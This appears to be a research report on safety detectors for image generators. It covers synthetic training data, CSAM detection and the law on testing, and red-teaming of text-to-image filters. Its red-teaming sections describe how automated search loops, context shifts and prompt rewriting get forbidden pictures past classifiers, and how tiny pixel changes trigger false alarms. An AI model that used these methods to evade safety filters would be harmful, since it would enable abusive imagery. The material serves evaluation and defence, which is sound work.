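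For disturbing pictures, such as photographs of injured people, the researchers lacked good examples of both classes. A person labelled 1,000 flagged photographs per class, and software copied those labels to very similar photographs. This automated 92.5% of the labelling, so people saw less disturbing material. The detector was more accurate than the previous best method, by 1.94 percentage points for disturbing pictures and 1.32 points for explicit ones. These gains are small, but they may not show the full effect on ordinary photographs because the test sets had their own selection of pictures.

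OpenAI made hard negatives artificially for DALL·E 3. Its classifier missed pictures in which only a small area was explicit, so the company pasted part of an explicit picture over 20% of a harmless one. A classifier trained on these could have learned to detect the pasted edges, so OpenAI also made a matching set with a harmless picture pasted in the same place.

On 64 difficult pictures, many with small explicit areas, the improved classifier caught 41 (64.1%), up from 31 (48.4%). Checking three overlapping crops of each picture instead of only the centre raised the total to 50, but this gain came from covering more of the picture, not from further improvement to the classifier.

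### Starting from a pretrained model

A model needs fewer labels if it has already learned useful features from other data. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they used uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples the model is least certain about for labeling. Models without pretraining gained nothing from it or did worse. A pretrained model seems better at picking examples that show which of several possible rules the user intends.

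*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, 2023) describes a system in which a user builds an image classifier by labelling a few pictures at a time. The system uses existing embeddings that match images with text, so it can search over 10 million pictures and retrain within minutes on a desktop computer. In under five minutes, users built classifiers that beat ones relying only on a text description. An operator could use this kind of few-shot adaptation when a new type of abuse appears, although a classifier built from so few examples would need careful testing.

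Developers can also pretrain a detector on data that need no safety labels. *InGuard* pretrains on ordinary photographs, which helped most when it had only 5,000 labelled latents.

### When a detector learns the generator's style

Tamkin and colleagues give a simple example of an ambiguous task, in which a model trained only on red squares and blue circles has to classify a blue square. The training data don't settle whether it should go by colour or shape. A detector's task is ambiguous in the same way if all its harmful training prompts come from a language model and all its harmless ones from real users. The detector could score perfectly in training by recognising the language model's phrasing, punctuation or typical prompt length. It would then miss harmful requests from real users and flag harmless prompts that a language model wrote.

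Real data can cause the same problem. Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. Jing and colleagues' system uses a small classifier to decide how strongly to alter each prompt. Like HiddenGuard and IGD, it was trained on collections of harmful prompts and harmless photo captions, so it may partly be sorting prompts by source rather than by harm. Adding the team's own safe rewrites to the harmless examples might have made this shortcut less useful.

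hfmlsoc's first filter was partly protected against this. Much of its harmful data came from Cursor Grok 4.5, and many of its harmless prompts were real requests from Reddit and elsewhere. But the same model also rewrote harmful prompts as safe ones, and these made up 1,789 of the 15,617 harmless training examples. The filter therefore couldn't treat everything in that model's style as harmful without making many mistakes in training.

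*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a filter for chatbot prompts, takes this approach much further. Its developers generated prompts in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, with the same style and vocabulary but different intentions. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about investigating a fire. They also imitated the style of real prompts, because they had noticed synthetic ones tend to be too clean and explicit. The smaller version of the filter had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, higher than much larger open models. Large amounts of synthetic data can evidently work, at least with this much quality control. However, some of the prompts they imitated came from the training portions of benchmarks, so the filter may do less well on traffic with a different style.

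Synthetic examples can also be too similar to one another. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, replaced the undesirable examples in several training sets with generated ones and tested the resulting detectors on the original test data. The examples were chatbot answers with faults such as toxicity or flattery. The researchers generated them by adding a vector to a language model's internal activations to push it towards the fault they wanted.

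A stronger push generally made the fault clearer but the answers less varied, and it changed their length. Only 29 of 112 datasets made this way produced a better detector than data made by simply asking the model for bad answers. For flattery and for answers that contradicted their source, datasets that showed the fault more clearly tended to produce worse detectors. A developer who checks only whether each synthetic example is harmful could therefore choose the wrong dataset.

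### Testing on real traffic

A test set from the same generator as the training data won't reveal shortcuts the detector has learned, because they will work there too. The developer needs a sample of real traffic that people have labelled without seeing the detector's scores, and that nobody has used for training. If recall is much lower on this sample than on synthetic prompts, the detector has probably learned something specific to the synthetic data. If it flags harmless synthetic prompts much more often than harmless real ones with similar content, it is probably reacting to the style of the synthetic prompts.

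OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 3 show that testing only on red-team data can be misleading. The first version of its image classifier had an AUC of 98.4% on a red-team set but only 63.7% on data from the trial with early users. The final version scored 98.8% and 85.1%, so the red-team set alone would have shown almost no improvement. Changing the training settings accounted for almost half of the gain on the trial data, adding 10.2 points. The rest came from changes to the data: cleaning the labels added 7.2 points, more clean data 1.5 and the pasted pictures 2.5.

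Examples found by red-teaming are useful for training a detector, but they can't replace a sample of ordinary traffic for testing it. A developer who repeatedly picks the version that does best on one test sample will eventually need a new sample, because those choices fit the detector to the old one.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of requests that people must review for such a test, but the resulting estimate of recall can be rough. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 requests. Reviewers read all 1,000, plus a random 1,980 of the 99,000 that it didn't flag. They find 300 harmful requests in the first group and four in the second. Each of those four represents 50 unflagged requests, so the detector missed an estimated 200, and its estimated recall is 300 out of 500, or 60%. If the reviewers had happened to find two instead of four, the estimate would have been 75%, and with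 eight it would have been 43%.

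## Detecting child abuse material without lawful training images

The methods in the previous section all depend on someone collecting, writing or labelling harmful examples. Most developers can't lawfully do this for images of child sexual abuse. Possessing or creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in the United States, as OpenAI notes in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. A team therefore can't lawfully buy a dataset, borrow one from other researchers or generate one with its own model.

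Testing a classifier is just as difficult. A developer can measure its false-positive rate on lawful pictures, such as family photographs and legal adult material, but not its recall, because that requires examples of the abuse material it is supposed to catch.

As Martin reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026), Ofcom finalised rules in November that would require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

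### Matching known images

Hash matching lets a company check pictures against known abuse images without having the originals. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold the images computes their fingerprints, or hashes, and the company needs only the list of hashes. These systems generally use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.

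Hash matching can have a far lower false-positive rate than a classifier because unrelated pictures rarely have similar hashes. Suppose each hash has 256 bits and the system reports a match if at most 31 bits differ. If the bits were random, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real hashes aren't perfectly random, so this calculation is only approximate.

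Hash matching also misses new synthetic images. A newly generated picture isn't a copy of anything on the list, so its hash is usually as far from every entry as that of any unrelated picture. Scanning a phone against the British police database can't detect anything outside that database. The database holds millions of files, and the scan takes about 15 seconds, according to a factsheet in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) series.

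Hash matching would therefore find little in a generator's output. It is more useful for checking photographs that users upload for editing, and for screening training data. It can also find copies of a synthetic picture once an authorised body has added it to the list, but new pictures may appear faster than they can be added. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The stated percentage increase implies that it found 13 the year before.

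### Classifiers built with authorised partners

Recognising new abuse images requires a classifier, and a few organisations can lawfully work with the material needed to train one. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group with federal authorisation to handle child sexual abuse material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

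Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection software, relies on partners who are allowed to store and review child abuse images. If one of its models does badly, its engineers have to wait for the partners' feedback. Each round of active learning would therefore depend on another organisation.

An operator that licenses such a classifier can't build its own test set to check the supplier's recall figures. This is more serious for generated images, because some nudity detectors trained on photographs did worse on them in UnsafeBench, and a CSAM classifier trained on photographs might too. Only someone with authority to hold both photographic and generated CSAM could test this.

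### Separate signals for age and sexual content

A developer without that authority can combine two classifiers. One is trained on ordinary photographs to estimate people's apparent age, and the other is trained on legal adult material to recognise sexual content. The system flags an image if the first finds someone who looks under age and the second finds sexual content.

Requiring both classifiers to agree reduces false alarms but adds misses. Recall on the target images could be especially low, because neither classifier was trained on such images. An age estimator trained on clothed people with visible faces might fail when those cues are missing.

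Choosing the age threshold is another difficulty. Suppose an age estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. With a threshold of 18, it would classify a 17-year-old as an adult 37% of the time. Raising the threshold to 25 would cut that to 0.4%, but the system would then treat 84% of 22-year-olds as possible minors.

The system also has to link the age estimate and the detection of sexual content to the same person. Otherwise, it might flag a photograph of a school group in front of a nude statue. A service that bans all sexual pictures can avoid most of these problems by blocking on sexual content alone. It would need the age estimate only to decide whether to report the user or close the account.

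### What a text classifier can show

A classifier that checks only the text prompt needs no images. One public example is *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, which the Hugging Face account urtho released to filter prompts before they reach an image generator. It adds a small network to a 600-million-parameter embedding model.

urtho trained it on about 80,000 synthetic prompts, half of them in English. Requests for CSAM made up 30%, harmless prompts about children 25%, legal sexual prompts about adults 25% and other harmless prompts 20%. The two middle groups teach the classifier that neither a child nor sexual content is enough for a flag, much as the paired image classifiers require both signals.

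The test set has 4,633 prompts that urtho held back from training. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 7 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, for a recall of 99.4% and a precision of 99.5%. The set therefore must have contained about 1,207 harmful prompts and 3,426 harmless ones, which puts the false-positive rate at about 0.18%. The 95% Wilson interval for recall is 98.8% to 99.7%, much narrower than the one for hfmlsoc's filter.

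This is good evidence that the classifier can separate the kinds of prompt in its dataset. But language models wrote both the training and test prompts, and the card reports no tests on real requests or deliberately misspelled prompts. The models also refused 10% to 25% of the instructions to write harmful examples, so the dataset may underrepresent the kinds of prompt they refused most often.

The test may also be easier than it looks. urtho searched the data for sexual prompts about adults that contained words suggesting a minor, and for harmless prompts about children that contained sexual vocabulary. It removed both, a total of only 72 prompts, or about 0.09% of the data. The harmless examples therefore include very few prompts that combine sexual vocabulary with words suggesting a minor, such as requests for a puberty lesson diagram or an abuse-prevention poster. These are the hard negatives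 that matter most here. A simple rule that flags any prompt with both kinds of word might score well on this test but block these legitimate requests in practice.

The results for individual languages are less certain than the overall result. urtho reports a recall of at least 96% in each of 16 languages. If the harmful test prompts are divided among languages in the same proportions as the training data, each language other than English has only about 40, so one miss would lower its recall by 2.5 percentage points.

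Even if the error rates held in real use, many flags would be wrong. If one request in 1,000 asked for CSAM, about 36% of flags would be correct. If one in 10,000 did, about 5% would be. That many false flags may be acceptable for refusing requests but not for accusing someone of a serious crime. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that people review automated flags before a provider reports them. False reports also take up investigators' time. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) warned that AI-generated material would overload the American reporting system, which already received over 30 million reports a year.

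urtho advises operators not to rely on the classifier alone, and recommends adding human review and hash-based scanning of the output. Hash matching would miss most newly generated pictures, so an image classifier would be a more useful addition. Like any text filter, it also can't see uploaded photographs, which matters for editing services because some requests to AI Forensics' demos were aimed at minors.

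### Testing under British law

None of these substitutes can show how often a complete image system would produce CSAM. Testing this directly would mean prompting the system to generate CSAM, and each successful attempt would create an illegal image.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) could allow such tests. It received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the UK government. Section 111 lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. Testers could investigate whether someone had built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used to do so. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, explained that the government had widened an earlier proposal to cover extreme pornography and NCII as well.

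Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations. The government doesn't appear to have made any yet, so testers probably can't rely on the new defence. The regulations could attach conditions to each authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, and make breaches punishable by a fine. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

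The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says this targets people who optimise models for that purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. The offence was not in force in the August 2026 text on the official legislation website. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that other offences pending in that text took effect in November, so this one may also have taken effect since.

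Authorised testers could provide the missing recall figures by counting how many forbidden pictures get past a system's filters. It is less clear that they could use those pictures to train a better classifier. Section 111 covers activities "in connection with" testing a technology but doesn't mention training detectors, so much will depend on the regulations.

### Legal risk in the United States and the EU

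OpenAI says that American law forbids red teaming with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. The law is somewhat narrower. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, the federal statute section 1466A covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene, because the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn also concludes that the Constitution protects some AI-generated material, but not faked sexual images of real girls.

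This offers a tester little reassurance, because nobody can be sure what a prompt will produce before running it, and the tester might learn only in court whether the result was obscene. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

In September 2025, Mithani found no federal protection for testers. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. In April 2026, OpenAI was still asking for federal protection for good-faith red teaming with images and similar protection from the states.

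Two related bills in Congress wouldn't fill the gap. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), the first would give developers limited civil immunity if they screened training datasets under a voluntary federal framework, but it had made no progress since its introduction in July 2025. The second, which reached the House in May 2026, would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, as BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) explains.

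OpenAI also wants states to make clear that deliberately trying to generate CSAM is a crime even if the system blocks the attempt. Such a law would make protection for testers more important, because red teamers enter the same kinds of requests as offenders and could face legal risk even if every safeguard worked.

The law is less clear in the EU, which appears to have no EU-wide authorisation for testers like the one planned in Britain. The EU's ban on nudification systems doesn't by itself permit anyone to test for CSAM. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) studied the related question of who is liable when users generate CSAM. They warn that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk for providing a generative model, although they can take steps to reduce it. A researcher in the EU would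 therefore need advice on national law before testing or releasing a model.

### The dispute over wider testing powers

The main argument for allowing tests, made in Hanson's letter, is that developers otherwise can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. The law that prevents these tests doesn't stop offenders in practice. The Technology Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises companies to imitate real misuse while staying within the law, but the law forbids the most realistic test of an image generator.

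Developers still need to test a model after filtering its training data. Thorn suggests that a model able to draw both children and nude adults could combine the two, so a developer might try to remove one of them from the data. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that, in preliminary research, her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, but the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. Researchers can lawfully use harmless combinations like this to study what a generator can do, but the results don't show whether a detector would catch the illegal combination.

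One objection is that offenders could pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would make false claims harder but could exclude independent researchers. Britain's plan to authorise testers in advance seems a better answer, because someone caught with illegal images couldn't simply claim afterwards to have been testing. But it would be slower and would let the government choose the testers.

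*Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post, supports Pfefferkorn's call for a change in the law but questions whether xAI, the developer of Grok, has much interest in making its model safer. Pfefferkorn has also met resistance in Congress from people who think a safe harbour would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. Legal protection removes an excuse for not testing but doesn't require companies to test, and neither do Sections 111 and 112 of the British Act. Some campaigners called for further measures when the government announced the British plan, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

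The tests could also do harm. A successful test creates an abusive image that might resemble a real child, and someone may have to look at it to confirm the result. British regulations could reduce these risks by requiring testers to delete images promptly, restrict access to them and limit how many each test produces.

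## Red teaming: finding what a detector misses

A detector can score well on an ordinary test set and still have large blind spots, because the set contains only the kinds of prompt and picture that its creators thought of, often the same kinds as the training data. A red team tries to find and measure the errors that such a test misses, and to give developers what they need to fix them. For gore, hate imagery and adult nudity, developers can usually ask the system for pictures it should block and see which ones get through, although the law forbids this for CSAM.

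A red team's success rate is the share of its attempts that produce a forbidden image. It doesn't measure what share of harmful requests the detector would miss in ordinary traffic, because most users don't search for weak points.

### Four assumptions that can fail

Many misses happen because a detector relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for every request:

- Harmful requests contain recognisable words. Altered spelling, invented words and unfamiliar languages break this assumption.
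- Harmful pictures come from requests with an obvious intention. Sometimes every word is innocent and the generator draws something forbidden anyway, whether or not the user wanted it.
- The forbidden content is the main subject of the picture. An image classifier may miss it if it is small or surrounded by harmless things.
- Each request can be judged alone. Several edits may look harmless one at a time but add up to a forbidden picture.

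An image classifier doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so it can catch forbidden pictures that come from disguised or innocent-looking requests. A prompt filter may do better when the forbidden content is hard to notice in the picture, since the request might still name it. When a user makes a series of edits, the operator needs to check every result and the account's recent history.

### What people found in Adversarial Nibbler

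*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. Participants who submitted a harmful picture had to state the method they had used, describe the picture plainly, and identify the type of harm and any group it targeted.

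Of the 214 people who tried the platform, 88 submitted something. The round produced over 10,000 prompt-image pairs with safety labels from automatic classifiers, and about 1,500 of the pairs also have detailed human labels. Five professional raters checked each submission, and the participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe. A bonus for variety discouraged people from submitting the same trick repeatedly.

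Participants reported using no particular method in half of the submissions. An automated attack built around known techniques might never try such prompts. The participants' explanations also revealed two approaches that the organisers' questionnaire had not listed. One was wordplay, including negation, and the other exploited gaps in the generators' knowledge of religion, culture and history. Some phrases are harmless to most people but have a specific meaning in one community, so whether a red team finds them depends on its members.

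Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' labels with those of five text classifiers and seven image classifiers. They counted an item as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe. By that standard, the text classifiers together missed 69% of the unsafe prompts, and the image classifiers missed 14% of the unsafe pictures. The text classifiers did worst on coded language and on prompts describing something that looks like the forbidden content.

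Even a text classifier that agreed perfectly with the raters about the prompts would have missed many of the unsafe pictures. Of the 657 prompts that both the raters and the classifiers labeled safe, 64% produced an unsafe picture. This percentage can't be applied to everyday use, because participants submitted only pictures they thought were harmful.

The results also depend heavily on who took part. One person contributed 37% of the submissions, so the researchers analyzed only a sample of that person's entries. About 70% of visitors to the site came from North America and Europe, and almost none came from Africa.

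The raters largely agreed with participants about sexual pictures but not about stereotypes. Participants reported 821 pictures as sexual, and at least three raters confirmed sexual content in 769 of them. Participants reported 407 pictures for stereotypes, and at least three raters agreed on only 3. A detector trained on the raters' majority view would therefore miss almost everything participants reported as stereotyping.

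### Automating the search

Competitions like this take months, and participants have to look at disturbing pictures. An automated red team replaces most of this work with a loop. A language model, the proposer, writes a prompt, and the generator makes a picture from it. A judge, usually one or more image classifiers, labels the picture safe or unsafe. The proposer then uses the result to write the next prompt.

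Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, built an early version at Amazon. Their proposer works from a few example prompts. When Q16 or NudeNet flags a picture, the new prompt can replace one of the examples. One way to decide whether it should is to score each possible set of examples X:

score(X) = λ₁·effectiveness(X) + λ₂·diversity(X)

Effectiveness is the sum of the two classifiers' scores for the resulting pictures, and diversity measures how much the prompts differ in meaning. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between effectiveness and diversity.

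When Mehrabi and colleagues optimized only for effectiveness, 85.2% of the prompts succeeded against Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 57.1% of the prompts were unique. Against a version with extra safety steering, 90.8% succeeded and just 30.8% were unique. When they instead replaced only the most recently added example, 63.1% succeeded against the ordinary version and 94.2% were unique. This more varied set may be more useful to a developer despite its lower success rate, because repeated copies of one prompt reveal only one weakness, and fixing it would make the whole set look solved.

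*ART* (2024) looks for prompts that an ordinary user might write. It left FLIRT out of its comparison because it found FLIRT's prompts openly harmful, although FLIRT can also favour prompts that a toxicity filter scores as mild. ART splits the proposer's job between a vision-language model, which looks at each picture and suggests changes, and a language model, which rewrites the prompt. It then discards the prompt if any of four text classifiers flags it.

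The system generates five pictures from each remaining prompt and counts a success if any of six image classifiers flags any of them. The success rate was 56% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% on version 2.1 and 63% on the larger XL model. Version 2.1 produced sexual pictures from apparently safe prompts even though its developers had filtered such material out of the training data. All three models ran without their usual safety checker, so these rates describe the generators and the text classifiers, not a complete service.

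### Context shifts

*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses automated search to look for failures in image classifiers. It studies "context shifts", in which a prompt changes the harmless parts of a scene and leaves the forbidden content in place. A classifier that recognises the content against an empty background may miss it against a busier one.

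The team generated 36,000 forbidden pictures with varied contexts. Each classifier missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The classifiers included general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, so the problem isn't limited to small, old detectors like NudeNet. The range suggests that an operator could avoid many of these misses by choosing a different classifier.

Xie and colleagues then used the misses to train a language model that rewrites new prompts. The rewritten prompts were up to six times as likely as the originals to evade detection. The largest gain must have come where detection had been fairly good, because a sixfold increase is possible only if less than 17% of the original prompts got through.

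The rewritten prompts also worked on commercial systems, including Nano Banana and the video generators Sora and Veo 3. On DALL-E 3, the chance of getting a forbidden picture rose from zero to over 50%. If the classifiers behind these services share a weakness, combining two of them would add less protection.

### How the judge distorts the success rate

Most of these success rates depend on an automatic judge, which makes mistakes. To measure how much these mistakes can affect the rates, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, labelled about 1,300 generated pictures by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of the judges that earlier red-teaming papers had used. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, with strict written criteria that they had revised after looking at its false alarms. The table shows the results for nudity on two commercial systems.

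| Judge | Precision, DALL-E 3 | Recall, DALL-E 3 | Precision, GPT-Image-2 | Recall, GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 71% | 24% |
| Q16 | 27% | 57% | 80% | 19% |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini with written criteria | 67% | 70% | 68% | 71% |

A judge's recall divided by its precision gives the number of pictures it flags for each true violation. For every 100 violations in the GPT-Image-2 sample, NudeNet flagged about 34 pictures, InternVL2 about 288 and Gemini about 104. Depending on the judge, the success rate measured on the same pictures could therefore be a third of the true rate or nearly three times the true rate. Gemini's total is close to the true count only because its misses and false alarms almost cancel out.

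A search loop makes the problem worse because the proposer gets credit for whatever the judge flags, so it learns to produce false alarms as well as real violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three published methods and checked the results with their Gemini judge. The first method's success rate was 100% by its own measure and zero by Gemini's. The second succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts by its own measure and on 5 by Gemini's. The third had reported success on 17 of 33 prompts, but only 3 of its 990 image requests produced a violation by Gemini's measure. The team reconstructed some methods without the original data, so part of the drop could come from imperfect copies.

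The team's own method is also called RISE. It searches for general strategies that can produce many prompts. The next table shows its best results for nudity. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of three pictures is a violation.

| System | Success rate, Gemini judge | Success rate, human check |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

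Even a judge calibrated against human labels overstated success by 55% to 83% here. Xie and colleagues report a figure of over 50% for DALL-E 3. The two teams used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify checking how each team decided what counted as a violation.

Human labels aren't perfect either. Members of Kharlapenko's own team did the labelling, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no more than chance), was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity. For hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence it was only 0.24 to 0.38, so success rates for these categories are less certain.

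The success rate also depends on the number of pictures generated per prompt. If each picture has a 5% chance of being a violation, the chance of getting at least one violation is 14% with three pictures and 23% with five. The success rates for FLIRT, RISE and ART can't be compared without allowing for this.

To check for false alarms, ART tested ordinary photo captions in the same way, and 6.3% counted as successes. The six image classifiers together would produce about that rate if they wrongly flagged 1.3% of pictures, with five pictures drawn per caption. False alarms at this level would explain only a small part of ART's 56% success rate, but they may be more common on prompts about war or crime, which ART's search favours.

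Different judges can disagree about whether a red-teaming method has improved. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,000 of the 6,105 prompts that Adversarial Nibbler had by then collected over four rounds, and used four language models to expand them into 27,650 new ones in about 12 hours. The new prompts named 535 places, up from 58. The share of unsafe pictures rose from 15% to 36% according to the Stable Diffusion safety checker, but fell from 41% to 31% according to NudeNet and from 18% to 12% according to Q16.

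The comparison favored the original prompts. Participants had picked out those prompts' pictures as harmful, while the new prompts were judged on every picture they produced. A fall in the success rate is therefore unsurprising, but the higher rate from the Stable Diffusion checker is harder to explain.

### Whether retraining helps

The obvious way to fix the misses a red team finds is to add them to the detector's training data. The clearest success so far is HiddenGuard, where training on 25 successful attacks made further attacks much less successful. The later attacks were of the same kind as the 25 used for training, so the result doesn't show how the retrained detector would handle a different kind.

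Training on published attack prompts seems to add much less. *AEIOU* (2024), another version of the HiddenGuard paper, compares detectors trained with and without such prompts. The one trained without them still caught 98% to 100% of the prompts from five attack methods. Adding them to the training data raised overall recall from 98.29% to 98.33% and lowered the false-positive rate from 0.87% to 0.85%. However, an attacker who knew the defence could still get past the detector trained without them on more than a quarter of target prompts.

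Adaptive testing, in which the tester designs attacks for the particular detector, is much more informative than testing with a fixed list of attacks, but many papers still use fixed lists. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) tests its defence with four established attacks. One of them, SneakyPrompt, got no confirmed nudity from DALL-E 3 in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests. A defence that withstands SneakyPrompt may still fail against a method that works on current systems.

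There is some evidence that commercial services have fixed only specific weaknesses. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that handwritten prompts that used to work were often blocked, but their search, which didn't need a successful prompt to start from, still found violations on every system. OpenAI had also trained DALL-E 3's classifier to stop missing small explicit areas, a weakness related to context shifts. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that scenes with inconspicuous content remained a problem, although OpenAI may have changed the filters in the meantime.

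A stricter threshold can also stop attacks without retraining. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two kinds of attacker against a system with a moderation threshold of 0.85, and the attackers succeeded with up to 13% of pictures. Neither kind succeeded when the team lowered the threshold to 0.05 and left the generator unchanged. Those results don't include false alarms, which the lower threshold would probably increase.

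### The effect on harmless pictures

Retraining can also raise the false-positive rate. If most of the newly added harmful pictures show busy scenes, the detector may learn to flag harmless busy scenes too. Adding hard negatives, which here are harmless pictures with similar backgrounds, should reduce this risk.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) illustrates this trade-off by comparing an ordinary CLIP image encoder with encoders trained on deliberately altered pictures. The ordinary encoder was the most accurate on unaltered safe pictures, but its accuracy fell below 6% when the researchers altered the pictures to mislead it. The extra training is most likely to be worth the lost accuracy for checking uploads, where users control the pixels.

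Attackers can also cause false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tests an attack that makes Llama Guard 3 Vision classify harmless photographs as unsafe. Changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 caused false alarms 77% of the time with general questions about the picture, and 78% of the time with realistic requests such as editing it. The researchers had already removed any questions that caused false alarms with the unaltered photographs, so the rate without the attack was zero. Someone could use this attack to get another person's pictures blocked, so a red team that looks only for missed harm would overlook part of the risk.

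### Testing a repair

To compare a retrained detector fairly with the old one, a team needs to set both to the same false-positive rate, measured on harmless examples that resemble the red team's finds. Suppose retraining raises recall on those finds from 60% to 80% but also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The old detector might also have reached 80% recall if the team had lowered its threshold until it flagged 3% of harmless items.

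The team should also hold back whole attack methods or types of harm for testing, instead of a random sample of prompts. With a random split, near-copies of the same attack could end up in both training and test data. Jing and colleagues, for example, tested PromptSafe on five types of harm that they had left out of training, including self-harm and harassment.

Almost any new version of a detector will also look better when tested on old finds. The red team kept those cases because the old detector missed them, so a different detector will catch some of them even if it is no better overall. The team therefore needs to run a new search against the repaired detector, with the same budget and with people checking the results. If that search finds just as many violations by other methods, the repair has fixed only the known cases.

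### What to publish

Publishing the prompts that got past a detector lets other researchers check the results and helps small developers who can't afford a red team. It also gives people who want forbidden pictures a list of prompts to try. Developers may also train their detectors on these prompts, and a high score on them would then no longer show that a detector can catch new ones.

Researchers have drawn the line in different places:

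| Work | Published or promised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Three datasets, trained models | – |
| Adversarial Nibbler | Prompts, labels, a tool for browsing them | Results for each generator |
| From Seed to Harvest | Code and data to reproduce the method | The new prompts |
| RISE | Search software, test system, criteria for three kinds of harm | Prompts, strategies, unsafe pictures, criteria for hate and suicide |

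Adversarial Nibbler leaves out results for each generator, partly to avoid advertising weaknesses. It also notes that providers could change their filters during the competition, which would make a ranking misleading. Kharlapenko and colleagues say they contact affected companies before publication to give them a chance to fix their systems.

Old prompts seem to pose little danger to well-defended services. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts released by another research team. According to their Gemini judge, 0.8% got past DALL-E 3's safeguards and none worked on GPT-Image-2. The same prompts could be more harmful on a system whose operator never updates its filters.

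Withholding prompts gives only limited protection if the search software is public, because someone could use it to repeat the search. RISE used about 4,000 image requests for each full run against a commercial system. A provider might notice thousands of failed attempts from one account, but not if the attacker spread them over many accounts or ran the search on a private copy of an open-weight model.

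A reasonable compromise is to send working prompts privately to the affected providers and to researchers who agree to keep them secure. The public report can still describe the kind of failure, the error rates of each detector and judge, the number of pictures per prompt, and the false-positive rate before and after any repair. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same weakness without receiving a ready-made attack.

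## Why hosted moderation does not follow open weights

When a red team reports a weakness, a company that runs its image model on its own servers can fix the filter for every user at once. If a company has published the model's weights, it can release a better filter, but each person running a copy decides whether to install it.

### What a hosted provider controls

ChatGPT users can't skip OpenAI's checks on prompts, uploaded photographs and generated images, because they all run on OpenAI's systems. In its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes retraining its safety model in response to feedback. The company also monitors use live and afterwards, and runs several evaluation stages for higher-risk categories involving minors.

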